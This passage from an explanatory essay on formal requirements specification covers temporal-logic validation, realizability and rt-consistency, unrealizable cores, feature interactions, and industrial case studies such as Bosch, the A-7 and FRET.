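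Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a specification is valid only if every plan that meets it wins.

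Some participants saw the same specification as indented English text or as a decision tree, but neither format significantly improved accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot fully explain the errors. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

The experiment does not show that engineers get 55% of their specifications wrong, because the game was new to everyone and most participants had no training in formal methods. But the specifications were also short compared with those of a real robot. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone except the authors.

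In *STL*, a follow-up study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples helps people validate specifications. One group had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. A second group did the same while software checked that each route met the specification, and a control group just answered. Accuracy across the 55 participants was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. The rise from 45% in the earlier study is hard to interpret, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three, and guessing would give about 50%. Three winning routes are also weak evidence that no losing route exists.

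A more promising approach is to have software choose the examples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a learner that keeps several candidate formulas and has the user accept or reject a trace that satisfies one candidate but violates another. In the paper's delivery example, one candidate requires only that each pickup be followed later by a delivery. The learner shows the user a trace with two pickups and then one delivery, which satisfies that candidate. When the user rejects the trace, the learner can eliminate the candidate.

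The table for FSM-007 could be used as the same kind of question. An engineer who sees it only has to say whether the autopilot was allowed to stay in MANEUVER, and the software can handle the formulas. But the method assumes that the user knows the answer.

### Do most systems have a specification at all?

Users often do not know what a specification should allow. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025), Dodds, who scopes projects for the formal-methods company, describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour and hearing that they had never thought about the situation. Outside a few fields, he writes, "we have reason to believe that no precise and coherent specification can be written".

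Dodds thinks that once engineers have a good specification, proving a system correct is expensive but not fundamentally difficult. Useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe behaviour at a clear boundary, designers and users agree on them, and they change little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have specifications like this, and they are the best-known successes of formal verification.

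Most other systems have too many partial specifications that do not match one another. Clients have given Dodds a two-slide presentation and a 7,000-page requirements document. When his team finds that a system departs from such a document, the client may answer that it doesn't matter, or that the feature changed six months ago. He expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify the compilers and microkernels and then get stuck, because easier proofs will not help them decide what a system should do.

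Dodds's main example is PDF, which has a published standard, many programs that read it and an enormous supply of files. Galois spent several years trying to formalize the format for SafeDocs, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, but many real files break the standard. Users blame the program when a file will not open, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection, some files were clearly good and some clearly malicious, but the researchers could not classify most of them. Dodds says the resulting formal specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor defined what they should do.

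The PDF example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Dodds draws. A precise and coherent specification could require PDF readers to reject every file that breaks the standard, but few people would use such a reader because it would refuse documents that other programs open. PDF lacks an agreed way to treat faulty files, and such agreement can sometimes be reached. The HTML standard, for example, now specifies how browsers should parse malformed pages as well as correct ones.

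Removing ambiguity from a specification can take a long time. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* notes that committees had worked on version 2.0 of the PDF standard for 13 years in all, with no guarantee that they had removed every ambiguity.

SafeDocs also achieved a good deal without a complete specification. DARPA reports that participants proposed 117 changes to remove ambiguities from the PDF standard, and that ISO had approved solutions for 88 of them. Participants also built a machine-readable description of the objects a PDF file can contain, which the PDF Association publishes free as the *Arlington PDF Model*. According to the association, the model exposed malformed files already in circulation and led to several corrections to the standard. The model describes a file's structure but does not settle how PDF readers should repair broken files. Programmers can use it without waiting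 for an answer to that question.

Dodds accepts that partial specifications are valuable. The programming language Rust has a checker that guarantees programs in the language's safe subset will not make memory errors, and programmers can rely on this without specifying what their programs are for. Dodds also counts a test case as a limited specification. Hillel Wayne takes a similar view in his newsletter Computer Things, where he treats a specification as any statement that, if false, would show that the system does not meet its requirements. "The maximum of 1, 3 and 2 is 3" is such a statement, even though it covers only one input.

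A partial specification is useful when somebody can name a failure to rule out, even if they cannot describe everything the system should do. An engineer who is unsure whether the duty in FSM-007 should lapse may still be certain that the autopilot must never enter TRANSITION on bad sensor data, and can prove that property separately. Such a proof does not cover any other behaviour. For example, a PDF reader with no memory errors may still display the wrong page.

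As engineers add such statements one at a time, they also have to make sure that a single system can meet them all. Another requirement in the slides by Katis and colleagues is that the autopilot must move from MANEUVER to STANDBY when the pilot is in control and the data are good, and stay there for five ticks. It looks as reasonable as FSM-007, and the researchers use FRET to check whether any autopilot could satisfy both.

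## When can no system satisfy a set of requirements?

The autopilot can be unable to satisfy both requirements. Suppose it is in MANEUVER when the pilot takes control, and at the same tick the system is supported and the data are good. FSM-007 requires TRANSITION at one of the next five ticks. If the other requirement means STANDBY at all five, the autopilot must violate one of them. This problem never arises if the pilot never takes control under those conditions. Whether the requirements conflict therefore depends on which environment behaviours the system must handle, and researchers' definitions of conflict differ on this point.

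### Satisfiable and realizable

A set of requirements is satisfiable if at least one trace meets all of them. Many papers call this consistency. "G grant" and "G ¬grant" together are unsatisfiable, because the grant signal would have to be on and off at once.

A set is realizable if some system can meet it whatever the environment does. The environment controls the inputs and the system controls the outputs. At each step the environment chooses its inputs, then the system chooses its outputs, knowing every input so far and none of the later ones. A rule for making these choices is called a strategy. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) defines it as a function σ from finite input histories to outputs. The requirements are realizable if there is a σ such that, for every infinite input sequence x0, x1, x2 and so on, this trace meets them:

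```
step 0    inputs x0    outputs σ(x0)
step 1    inputs x1    outputs σ(x0 x1)
step 2    inputs x2    outputs σ(x0 x1 x2)
```

Every realizable set of requirements is satisfiable, since running the strategy on any input sequence produces a trace that meets them. Lorch and colleagues point out that the converse can fail only when the environment controls some of the variables. In one of their examples, a counter at a door must go down by one for each person who enters, and must always show how many people have entered. These requirements are satisfiable because both hold if nobody ever enters, but they are not realizable because no counter can meet both once someone does.

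### A request and a cancellation

Here is a smaller pair, in which a client controls "request" and "cancel" and the system controls "grant":

```
G (request → X grant)
G (cancel → X ¬grant)
```

Each formula is reasonable, and this trace satisfies both:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | yes | no | no | no |
| cancel | no | yes | no | no |
| grant | no | yes | no | no |

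The pair is still unrealizable. The environment wins by raising request and cancel together at tick 0. This violates neither formula yet, but at tick 1 the system must turn grant on to satisfy one formula and off to satisfy the other. A tester who never sends both signals at once would not find the problem.

One repair is a priority rule. If cancel wins, the request formula becomes:

```
G ((request ∧ ¬cancel) → X grant)
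```

A system can now meet both formulas by granting exactly when the previous tick had a request and no cancellation. However, the client gets a weaker guarantee. A request that coincides with a cancellation gets no grant, and since neither formula requires a later grant for it, the client has to repeat it. If cancel stays on permanently, the client may never get a grant. Somebody also has to decide which signal takes priority, which is easy if cancel is an emergency stop but may be contentious if the two signals come from two customers.

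The other repair is to add a domain assumption, G ¬(request ∧ cancel). Neither formula changes, but, as with the arbiter's two clients, whoever builds the client must now ensure that the assumption holds. It would hold if request and cancel were separate positions on a single switch, but not if they were two buttons that two people could press at the same moment.

### Requirements that need knowledge of the future

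Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Consistency Checking over Specifications in Natural Languages*, give an example of another kind. The output must always equal the input three ticks from now:

```
G (output ↔ XXX input)
```

Every input sequence has an output sequence that satisfies this formula, namely the input sequence shifted three places. But the system has to produce its output at tick 0 before it receives the input at tick 3, so the environment can observe that output and then supply the opposite input.

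A short proof works even if the environment observes nothing. Two input sequences can agree at ticks 0, 1 and 2 and differ at tick 3. Any strategy gives the same output at tick 0 for both, because the inputs so far are identical, so that output must be wrong for one of them.

*Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) gives two reasons why a specification may be impossible to realize: it may be inconsistent, as in "g and not g", or it may require clairvoyance. The request-and-cancel pair doesn't fit either reason neatly, because it is satisfiable and requires no clairvoyance, but some input sequences leave the system with no acceptable output.

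The shifted-input formula also shows why the definition of realizability has to mention strategies. Lorch and colleagues, in a deliberately informal definition, call requirements realizable if for all inputs there exist outputs that satisfy them. If this definition were applied to whole runs, the shifted-input formula would count as realizable, because the definition doesn't require the system to commit to each output before the later inputs arrive.

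Reversing the formula to G (input ↔ XXX output) makes it realizable, because the system then only has to remember its last three inputs and repeat each one three ticks later. But a customer who wanted a prediction may have no use for a delayed copy. Another option is to change the environment instead of the requirement. In a factory, for example, a sensor placed further up the conveyor belt might provide the information three ticks earlier.

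### The game between system and environment

Computer scientists treat realizability as a game between two players, the system and its environment. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) describes a play as an infinite sequence of turns. In each turn, the environment sets its variables and the system responds. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification. A player's strategy is winning if the player wins every play in which they follow it, so the requirements are realizable exactly when the system has a winning strategy.

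For requirements like the request-and-cancel pair, where every violation occurs at a definite tick, a tool can solve the game by working backwards. It needs only four positions, which record what the last tick's signals require at the next tick: nothing, a grant, no grant, or both a grant and no grant. The fourth position is lost. The tool then marks as lost every position where the environment has some input that leads to a lost position whatever the system outputs, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here, raising both signals leads from any position to the lost one, so the system loses from the start. With the priority rule, no input leads to the lost position. The other three positions form the system's winning region, and the system wins by choosing outputs that keep the game within it.

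*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) recalls that two earlier attempts to synthesize programs from temporal logic checked only whether the specification was satisfiable and ignored the need to treat the environment as an adversary. In his slides, Pnueli credits Roni Rosner with claiming in 1988 that a realizable specification should hold in every possible environment, including a hostile one.

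The word "adversary" means only that the system must meet its requirements for every input sequence, not that a pilot is trying to defeat the autopilot. The proof has to cover even unlikely inputs unless a stated assumption excludes them. A verdict of "unrealizable" may therefore mean that engineers have been relying on an assumption without stating it. Lorch and colleagues count finding such assumptions among the benefits of the check.

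### Deadlines that collide later

With timing requirements, a conflict can become unavoidable well before the system violates any of them. In *rt-Inconsistency*, Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) call a set of requirements rt-inconsistent (rt stands for "real-time") if some finite history violates none of them but every continuation of it violates at least one. Otherwise, the set is rt-consistent.

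Their example concerns infrared lamps and a diagnostic signal called IRTest:

- Req1: if IRTest is on while the lamps are off, the lamps must not stay off for more than 10 seconds.
- Req2: if IRTest is on, the lamps must stay off for the next 6 seconds.

Suppose IRTest comes on at second 4, with the lamps off, and stays on until second 10. Req1 requires the lamps to come on by second 14. Req2 applies for as long as IRTest is on, so it requires them to stay off until second 16. At second 14 neither requirement has failed, but one of them must fail immediately afterwards. With a shorter test, a system could have met both.

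Post and colleagues suggest two repairs. An engineer can weaken Req2 so that it applies only if IRTest has not been on during the previous 10 seconds. Continuing the same test then no longer extends the ban on lighting the lamps. Alternatively, the engineer can add requirements that IRTest stay on for at most 3 seconds and then stay off for at least 10. A test that starts at second 4 then ends by second 7, Req2 allows the lamps on from second 13, and Req1 requires them to be on by second 14. If the signal comes from outside the lamp controller, the added requirements are domain assumptions, and somebody has to make sure the diagnostic equipment meets them.

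Post and colleagues checked the property on automotive requirements from Bosch and found errors that a plain consistency check could not have caught. Their tool turns the requirements into a model with clocks and searches it for a deadlock, a state from which time cannot advance without violating a requirement. The engineer may be able to work out a repair from the history the tool returns. For example, the engineer might limit IRTest's duration if it stays on too long, or require a gap if it comes back too quickly.

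Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency*, place rt-consistency between satisfiability and the game. Satisfiability asks for one good trace. Rt-consistency requires that, for every history without a violation, there is a good continuation. In the game, "for every input" and "there is an output" alternate at every step. This ranks the definitions by their logical form, but rt-consistency and realizability are different conditions, and neither implies the other:

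| Requirements | Satisfiable | Rt-consistent | Realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| G grant; G ¬grant | no | no | no |
| The request-and-cancel pair | yes | no | no |
| G (output ↔ XXX input) | yes | yes | no |
| G (start → X done); G ¬done, where the system controls both signals | yes | no | yes |
| The request-and-cancel pair, with priority for cancel | yes | yes | yes |

The shifted-input formula is rt-consistent because the definition does not separate inputs from outputs, so a good continuation may include whatever future inputs happen to match. In the start-and-done example, a system that never raises "start" meets both requirements, so they are realizable. But a history in which the system raises "start" violates neither requirement at first, and no continuation avoids a violation. A check for rt-inconsistency detects such histories even when a well-designed system would avoid them, so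 it is useful for checking the requirements but not for determining whether a system can satisfy them.

### How hard the questions are

According to *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (2008), Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that deciding satisfiability is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which temporal operators the formulas may use. A PSPACE problem can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known method for the hardest ones can take exponential time.

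Realizability is much harder. It is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows like an exponential of an exponential, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That is about 4 billion when n is 5 and about 18 quintillion when n is 6.

The standard method shows where the two exponentials come from. A tool first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace and accepts it if the formula holds. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and it may guess, for example, that a certain request is the last one. Because the automaton will act as the referee in a game, it cannot rely on guesses about future moves. The tool therefore converts it into one that never guesses, which can add a second exponential increase in size, and then solves the game. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes both increases as unavoidable. Ayrat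 Khalimov's doctoral thesis, *Reactive Synthesis: Branching Logics and Parameterized Systems* (2018), explains that a very powerful kind of computation can be encoded as a formula that is realizable exactly when the computation accepts its input, so a better algorithm cannot remove the worst case.

Bloem and colleagues write that these results gave synthesis a reputation as hopelessly intractable and discouraged people from trying it on systems of any size. Their alternative is a fragment of the logic called GR(1), short for General Reactivity of rank 1. Its central formula has this form, where GF p means that p holds infinitely often:

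```
(GF p1 ∧ ... ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ ... ∧ GF qn)
```

The p's are assumptions about the environment, and the q's are guarantees by the system. Engineers can add conditions on the first step and on each pair of neighbouring steps. The request-and-cancel pair fits this form directly because it relates each step only to the next.

Solving a GR(1) game takes at most on the order of m × n × N² steps, where N is the number of states and each step processes a whole set of states at once. This is far better than a double exponential, but N can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and twenty yes-or-no signals give about a million states. GR(1) also cannot express several separate promises of the form "if p happens infinitely often, so does q". Bloem and colleagues argue that GR(1) covers enough to be useful, and they used it to synthesize a buffer from an IBM tutorial and an arbiter for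 AMBA, a bus standard for chips.

### Finding the requirements that collide

If a tool reports only that 200 requirements conflict, an engineer still has to find the few that cause the conflict. A minimal conflicting subset, or core, is a set of requirements that conflict, but removing any one makes the rest of the subset compatible.

Bendík (2017), in *Consistency Checking in Requirements Analysis*, describes a simple way to find one. The tool removes a requirement and checks the rest. If they still conflict, it leaves that requirement out, and if the conflict has gone, it puts the requirement back. After trying each requirement once, it has a core. His example is a component that is expensive to start and stop:

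- Query: whenever a query arrives, the component eventually runs.
- No stopping: once the component is running, it never stops.
- Maintenance: again and again, the system goes down for maintenance and the component is not running.
- Restart: after maintenance, the component eventually runs again.

No trace meets all four requirements. Removing "query" leaves a conflict, so the tool drops that requirement. Removing any one of the other three ends the conflict, so those three form the core. A component that never starts satisfies both "no stopping" and "maintenance", although the two look contradictory.

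The core can change with the definition of conflict. Suppose the environment controls queries and the system controls everything else. Then "query", "no stopping" and "maintenance" are already unrealizable together, because the environment can force the component to start by sending one query. A satisfiability check does not detect this conflict, since a trace without queries meets all three requirements.

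Removing requirements one by one works because adding a requirement can never remove a conflict of either kind. Adding a requirement can, however, remove an rt-inconsistency. In an example by Jéron and colleagues, a system must respond to each request after 3 to 4 time units, and must go silent for 3 units starting 5 units after a repair signal. A request 3 units after the repair signal makes a violation inevitable. Adding a requirement that no request arrives for 5 units after a repair signal removes the conflict. Their algorithm therefore starts from pairs of requirements, looks for histories that make a violation inevitable, and checks each one against the full set. If the history breaks another requirement, the algorithm adds that requirement to the pair and searches again.

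One core may not be enough either. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, use the controller of a three-floor lift with buttons that stay on until the lift serves them. The lift must start on floor 1, move at most one floor at a time, never move up when there are no requests, eventually serve each request, and visit every floor infinitely often. These requirements are unrealizable, and the tool finds six cores:

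| Core | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | start on floor 1; no moving up without requests; visit floor 2 |
| 2 | start on floor 1; no moving up without requests; visit floor 3 |
| 3 | no moving up without requests; visit floors 1 and 2 |
| 4 | no moving up without requests; visit floors 1 and 3 |
| 5 | no moving up without requests; visit floors 2 and 3 |
| 6 | one floor at a time; no moving up without requests; serve floor 1; visit floor 3 |

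For the first five, the environment wins by never pressing a button. The lift can then never go up, so it cannot keep visiting a higher floor.

The sixth is harder to see. When the lift is on floor 3, the environment presses the button for floor 1 and then presses nothing else, so the lift has to come down. On floor 1, the request it is serving allows it to go up again, but only by one floor. The request then disappears, and the lift cannot go above floor 2. If it could move two floors at once, it could return to floor 3 and there would be no conflict, so the one-floor limit belongs to this core.

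"No moving up without requests" is the only requirement in all six cores, so it is the only one that could repair the whole set if changed by itself. But it may not be the mistaken one. Dropping the requirements to keep visiting floors 2 and 3 would also break up every core, and many building owners would prefer that to a lift that travels empty.

### Learning from the environment's winning moves

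A counterstrategy is a winning strategy for the environment. A tool computes it by solving the same game for the other player. The counterstrategy for the request-and-cancel pair is a single move, but the one for the shifted-input formula needs a rule, because the environment's move at tick 3 depends on what the system did at tick 0. *Spectra* (2019) describes tools that highlight a core in the specification's text and let an engineer step through a counterstrategy interactively.

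Kress-Gazit and Torfah warn that complex specifications can produce counterstrategies too large to inspect by hand. Some researchers prune the irrelevant parts or show only a selection of the environment's input sequences. *Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool*, a 2016 experience report, adds that tracing a failure to its cause takes a good understanding of both the specification and the controller that synthesis should produce. It concludes that synthesis requires much the same knowledge and skill as writing the module by hand.

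A tool can also use the counterstrategy to propose a repair. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) presents an algorithm that derives candidate assumptions to rule out the environment's winning behaviour. For the request-and-cancel pair, the obvious candidate is the assumption that the two signals never occur together, but someone would have to check whether the client can guarantee this.

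For the lift, a suitable assumption would be that at least one button is on infinitely often. The lift could then wait for a request whenever it needed to go up. This assumption weakens the specification only slightly. An unserved request keeps its button on, which keeps the assumption true, so a lift that ignored a waiting passenger would still violate the specification. If people stop calling the lift for good, the owner loses only the empty trips.

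## Why do real requirements conflict, and how often?

One person could have written all the lift's requirements in an afternoon, but large systems can involve many teams. *Finding Inconsistencies in Design Models and Requirements by Applying the SMARDT Process*, a paper about a development process at BMW, describes safety-critical systems that must meet hundreds of intertwined requirements from different teams. Each team's requirements can make sense for its own part and still contradict another team's.

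Telephone engineers met this problem early, as companies added optional features to the basic service. They used the term "feature interaction" for cases where two features work separately but at least one fails when a call involves both.

### Call forwarding and call screening

Bob forwards his calls to Carol's phone, and Carol has blocked calls from Alice. When Alice dials Bob's number, the network must either ring Carol's phone or block the call.

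Let "dial" mean that Alice dials Bob's number, and "ring" that Carol's phone rings with a call from Alice. While both features are on, they require:

```
Forwarding    G (dial → X ring)
Screening     G ¬ring
```

Like the request-and-cancel pair, these two requirements are satisfiable but unrealizable. The network can meet both as long as Alice doesn't dial Bob, but once she dials, it must break one. Engineers who test each feature separately won't find the conflict.

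Part of the difficulty is the phrase "a call from Alice". The screening equipment might check only the number that forwarded the call, which is Bob's, and let it through. If the engineers redefine "ring" for the screening feature to match, the formulas no longer contradict each other, but the conflict remains for Carol, who still picks up the phone and hears Alice.

The company has to choose a rule in advance:

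| Rule | What happens to Alice's call | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening wins | The network rejects it | Bob, who wanted somebody to answer his calls |
| Forwarding wins | Carol's phone rings | Carol, who blocked Alice |
| Voicemail | Alice leaves Bob a message | Bob, who has to call back |

We cannot choose between these rules by logic alone, because Bob and Carol want different things. If Bob is a plumber and Alice has a burst pipe, sending her to voicemail is a poor compromise. But if Alice has been harassing Carol, forwarding her call to Carol is much worse.

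The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of features. A network with 50 features has 1,225 pairs to check, and a 51st feature adds another 50. Some conflicts involve three features and don't appear in any pair.

### Missing exceptions and forgotten copies

People tend to state a general rule and leave out exceptions that seem obvious to them. *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Post and Hoenicke, 2012) gives an example from Bosch, the car-parts manufacturer. One requirement was that the system use the voltage value received from the bus, a data link, whenever the local measurement was unavailable. An engineer who rewrote this in structured English added the condition that the bus was not off. The engineer knew that a bus delivers no values when it is off, but the original requirement left this exception out.

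*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) started with 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller and ended with 42. The added ones came from talking to experts and reading the test cases. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) reports a missing exception in OpenAI's rules for its AI models. The rules require a model to obey local law and to tell users what it has omitted for legal reasons, but a law might forbid mentioning the omission.

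Writing requirements one at a time also produces duplicates. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) formalized 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. An earlier team had derived them by analyzing individual hazards, and several hazards often led to the same requirement. The 146 requirements became 117 distinct statements, even though some had to be split up. Duplicates are harmless while they match, but they can conflict if someone changes one copy and forgets the other.

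### Divergence

Forwarding and screening clash only in a particular situation. In 1998 Axel van Lamsweerde, Robert Darimont and Emmanuel Letier called this kind of conflict a divergence, and the situation that triggers it a boundary condition. Given domain assumptions W, requirements R1 to Rn diverge under a boundary condition B if three things are true:

1. W, B and all the requirements together are contradictory.
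2. If any one requirement is left out, the rest are compatible with W and B.
3. B can actually happen.

For the telephone features, B is "F dial", which means that Alice dials Bob at some point. If she does, the network can meet either requirement alone but not both, and nothing prevents her from dialling.

The second condition rules out a B that is contradictory by itself, since it would conflict with any requirement. It still allows the boundary condition "at least one of these requirements fails", under which almost any two requirements diverge. That is useless to an engineer, so later researchers added a condition to exclude this trivial case.

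A satisfiability check usually misses divergences because it accepts a trace in which B never happens. Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues encountered this problem in *Property Specification Patterns at Work* with the controller of a robot arm that picks up objects. Its 75 requirements were consistent, so the researchers inserted faults to see whether their tool would find them. One requirement limited a joint to 10 degrees per second when an object was within 20 cm. They added another that required the joint to turn faster than 15.5 degrees per second whenever the arm moved.

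These two look incompatible, but the tool still found a trace that satisfied every requirement. In that trace, the arm never moved while an object was close, which would make it useless for picking things up. The tool reported a conflict only after the researchers added a requirement that the arm must at some point move with an object 10 cm away.

*LTLGuard* (2026) uses a simpler example with the same structure. "Every request must be granted" and "requests will not be granted" are compatible if nobody makes a request. Adding the boundary condition, "some request will be made", as a third requirement makes the set unsatisfiable. An engineer who suspects a divergence can test for it the same way, by adding the boundary condition as a requirement and running the check again.

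Once engineers know the boundary condition, they can do more than drop a requirement. Suppose a library wants every book back within two weeks, but readers want to keep books as long as they need them. The two requirements diverge when somebody needs a book for three weeks. The library could make that rarer by buying more copies and lending some for longer. It could weaken its rule by allowing renewals unless another reader is waiting. Or it could enforce the deadline and let the reader borrow the book again later.

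### Sixteen sets of requirements at Bosch

Post and Hoenicke's study is the best of these for judging how often conflicts occur, because it gives results for every set they tried, including those without errors. The 16 sets came from projects in five areas of car engineering, including engine control and driver assistance. Each set specified one component and had between 9 and 81 requirements, and the sets had 497 requirements in total. Bosch's requirements engineers chose the sets as representative of their work, and people had already reviewed them by hand.

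Translating a requirement into structured English took two to three minutes on average, most of it spent working out what the original meant. The engineers responsible then reviewed the translations. A tool turned the sentences into a real-time logic and checked them for errors. The slowest check took about an hour and a half.

The tool ran out of memory on two sets. The other 14 were all satisfiable, but seven were rt-inconsistent, so their deadlines could conflict partway through a run. One set also contained a requirement that could never apply. It described what should happen when the driver brakes with the accelerator at 0, but another requirement put the accelerator's value "between 0 and 100", and its formal version excluded 0.

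The rt-inconsistencies were hard to repair. Post and Hoenicke needed up to ten rounds, because the tool would find another clash after they thought they had fixed a set. In one set of ten requirements, they deleted two, changed five and added seven. Size alone doesn't explain the errors, since the three smallest sets were all rt-inconsistent.

Requirements can be rt-inconsistent and still realizable, like the start-and-done example, so the inconsistencies don't mean that half of these components were impossible to build. But all seven sets needed correcting, and reviewers had missed the problem in each. Post and Hoenicke suspect that the reviews had already removed the plain contradictions. This seems likely, because two contradictory sentences are easier to spot than a conflict between deadlines, which appears only when somebody works through a particular sequence of events.

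### Tables for aircraft software

In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996), Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw of the Naval Research Laboratory checked the requirements for the flight program of the A-7, a US Navy aircraft. They used the laboratory's Software Cost Reduction (SCR) method, which sets out requirements in tables. A row might list the current mode, an event, and the mode the system should enter next.

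The tool looked for missing cases, where no entry covers a situation, and for overlaps, where two entries cover the same situation but give different answers. Only the overlaps count as conflicts. Two teams had already reviewed the document carefully, one of them the engineers who maintained the program.

The first experiment covered 36 tables that give a value for each combination of mode and condition. The tool reported 19 errors, 17 of which were real, and all 17 were missing cases. Nine arose because the tables omitted the third possible value of one variable, and three because the authors had increased the number of steering phases from three to four without updating every table. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that reviewers can find an overlap by looking at the table alone, but to find a missing case they need to know every value a variable can take. The document gave those values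 elsewhere or not at all.

The second experiment looked for overlaps in three much larger tables, with 700 rows that describe changes of mode. The tool found 57 overlaps, 54 of them in the weapons table. One of the other three occurs when the Doppler radar comes on while the aircraft is between 70 and 80 degrees of latitude and several other conditions hold. Two rows then send the navigation system into different modes. A few of the 57 may be harmless because the event that triggers them cannot occur. Many of the weapons overlaps came from the prose source documents.

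To find them, the tool compared 4,319 pairs of entries. All the checks in both experiments took about four minutes.

Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson ran similar checks on large parts of the requirements for TCAS II, a system that helps airliners avoid collisions. In their notation, a specification is complete if it states a response to every possible input event, and consistent if no event can lead to two different states. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that the tool found errors that an extensive manual review had missed, but they don't say how many.

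### Realizability checks with FRET

FRET's developers have applied the stricter test of realizability to several sets of requirements. The 13 requirements for the Lockheed Martin autopilot fall into three groups that can be checked separately, and two of the groups are unrealizable. One of the unrealizable groups has four cores, including the pair discussed earlier, FSM-007 and the requirement to enter STANDBY.

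A second case concerned an infusion pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. Earlier researchers had shown that its requirements were unrealizable and blamed two that could set different flow rates. One of them set the flow to zero in two of the pump's modes. FRET showed that these two requirements don't conflict by themselves, because a pump could satisfy both by never entering those modes. They conflict only when combined with a third requirement, which forces the pump into one of those modes when it receives certain inputs. FRET found eight cores in all.

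Checking requirements in pairs would therefore have missed this conflict. Narizzano and colleagues found that the typical core in their inconsistent test sets had only two members, but they generated those sets at random.

Some reported conflicts are mistakes in the formalization. FRET's developers checked 11 requirements for an aircraft that can hover and fly forwards, and the tool reported violations at the first step. Two requirements referred to a variable's previous value, which doesn't exist at that point. Once the developers defined an initial value, the requirements were realizable. *LTLGuard* also treats an inconsistency as a possible sign of a bad translation.

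A conflict may also depend on a number chosen during formalization. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about ten hours asking an expert what the dressing robot's requirements meant. They translated "timely" as within 5 ticks in one requirement and within 30 seconds in another, based on the expert's laboratory experience. If a deadline like this conflicts with another requirement, the engineer should check whether the number is right before redesigning anything.

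### Why there is no general rate

These are all case studies, so they do not show how often requirements conflict in general. The researchers worked with organizations that were willing to share documents, and chose material their tools could handle. They also defined conflict differently, so an average of their figures would be meaningless. The Bosch figure counts sets with at least one timing problem, the A-7 figure counts overlapping entries, and the FRET figures count unrealizable groups and cores.

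The number of conflicts found also depends on the stage at which the requirements are checked. In *SMT-based Consistency Analysis of Industrial Systems Requirements*, Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and colleagues (2017) checked 36 formal statements about the fuel display in Scania's heavy vehicles and found no conflict. They had expected this, because the display was already in operation and the team had derived some of the requirements from existing models or code. Accurate statements about one working system cannot contradict each other. The tool did find the faults they added deliberately, so it could find some conflicts.

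At Bosch, on the A-7 and on TCAS II, tools found errors in requirements that experienced people had already reviewed. These cases suggest that an organization that relies on manual review alone should expect to miss some errors.

### Must every conflict be removed?

The first reason to remove every conflict is that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a specification implies both p and ¬p. From p, it follows that "p or the aircraft is safe". Since ¬p rules out p, the specification implies that the aircraft is safe. Heitmeyer and colleagues therefore want engineers to check consistency before proving properties of the application. They also cite an estimate that correcting a requirements error late can cost up to 200 times as much as correcting it early.

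The logicians Dov Gabbay and Anthony Hunter argued in the early 1990s that people handle inconsistency differently from classical logic. People treat it as a signal to act, but not necessarily to remove it. For example, an airline may sell 110 tickets for 100 seats. It can't keep its promises to all the passengers if everybody turns up, but it doesn't cancel ten bookings straight away. It waits to see who arrives and has a rule for compensating anyone left behind.

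Steve Easterbrook and Bashar Nuseibeh applied this idea to requirements. They let each participant keep a separate description of the system, called a viewpoint, and recorded inconsistencies between viewpoints so people could deal with them later. An early compromise may hide a disagreement, or settle a question that a later change would have made irrelevant. If the telephone company decides on the first day that screening always takes priority, it may never find out why Bob needed his calls answered.

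Engineers still need to reason about a specification while it contains a known conflict. Hunter and Nuseibeh used a logic that blocks the derivation above. In this logic, you can't introduce "p or the aircraft is safe" and then use ¬p to conclude that the aircraft is safe. They also labelled each conclusion with the requirements used to derive it, so that engineers could see which conclusions depended on the conflict.

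I think both sides are right, but about different stages of the work. While people are still deciding what they want, recording a conflict is more useful than hastily repairing it. But someone has to settle it before the system runs, because Carol's phone will either ring or stay silent. Unless someone makes that decision deliberately, a programmer will make it by accident. Post and Hoenicke note that in ordinary practice, specialists in individual components are left to resolve ambiguities during implementation and testing, although the system's specialists would be better placed to do it.

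A conflict of interests can remain after a specification is made consistent. For example, an airline's overbooking rule defines what happens when too many passengers arrive, so staff can always follow it, even if the passengers left at the gate are unhappy.

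## How can a proof succeed and still say almost nothing?

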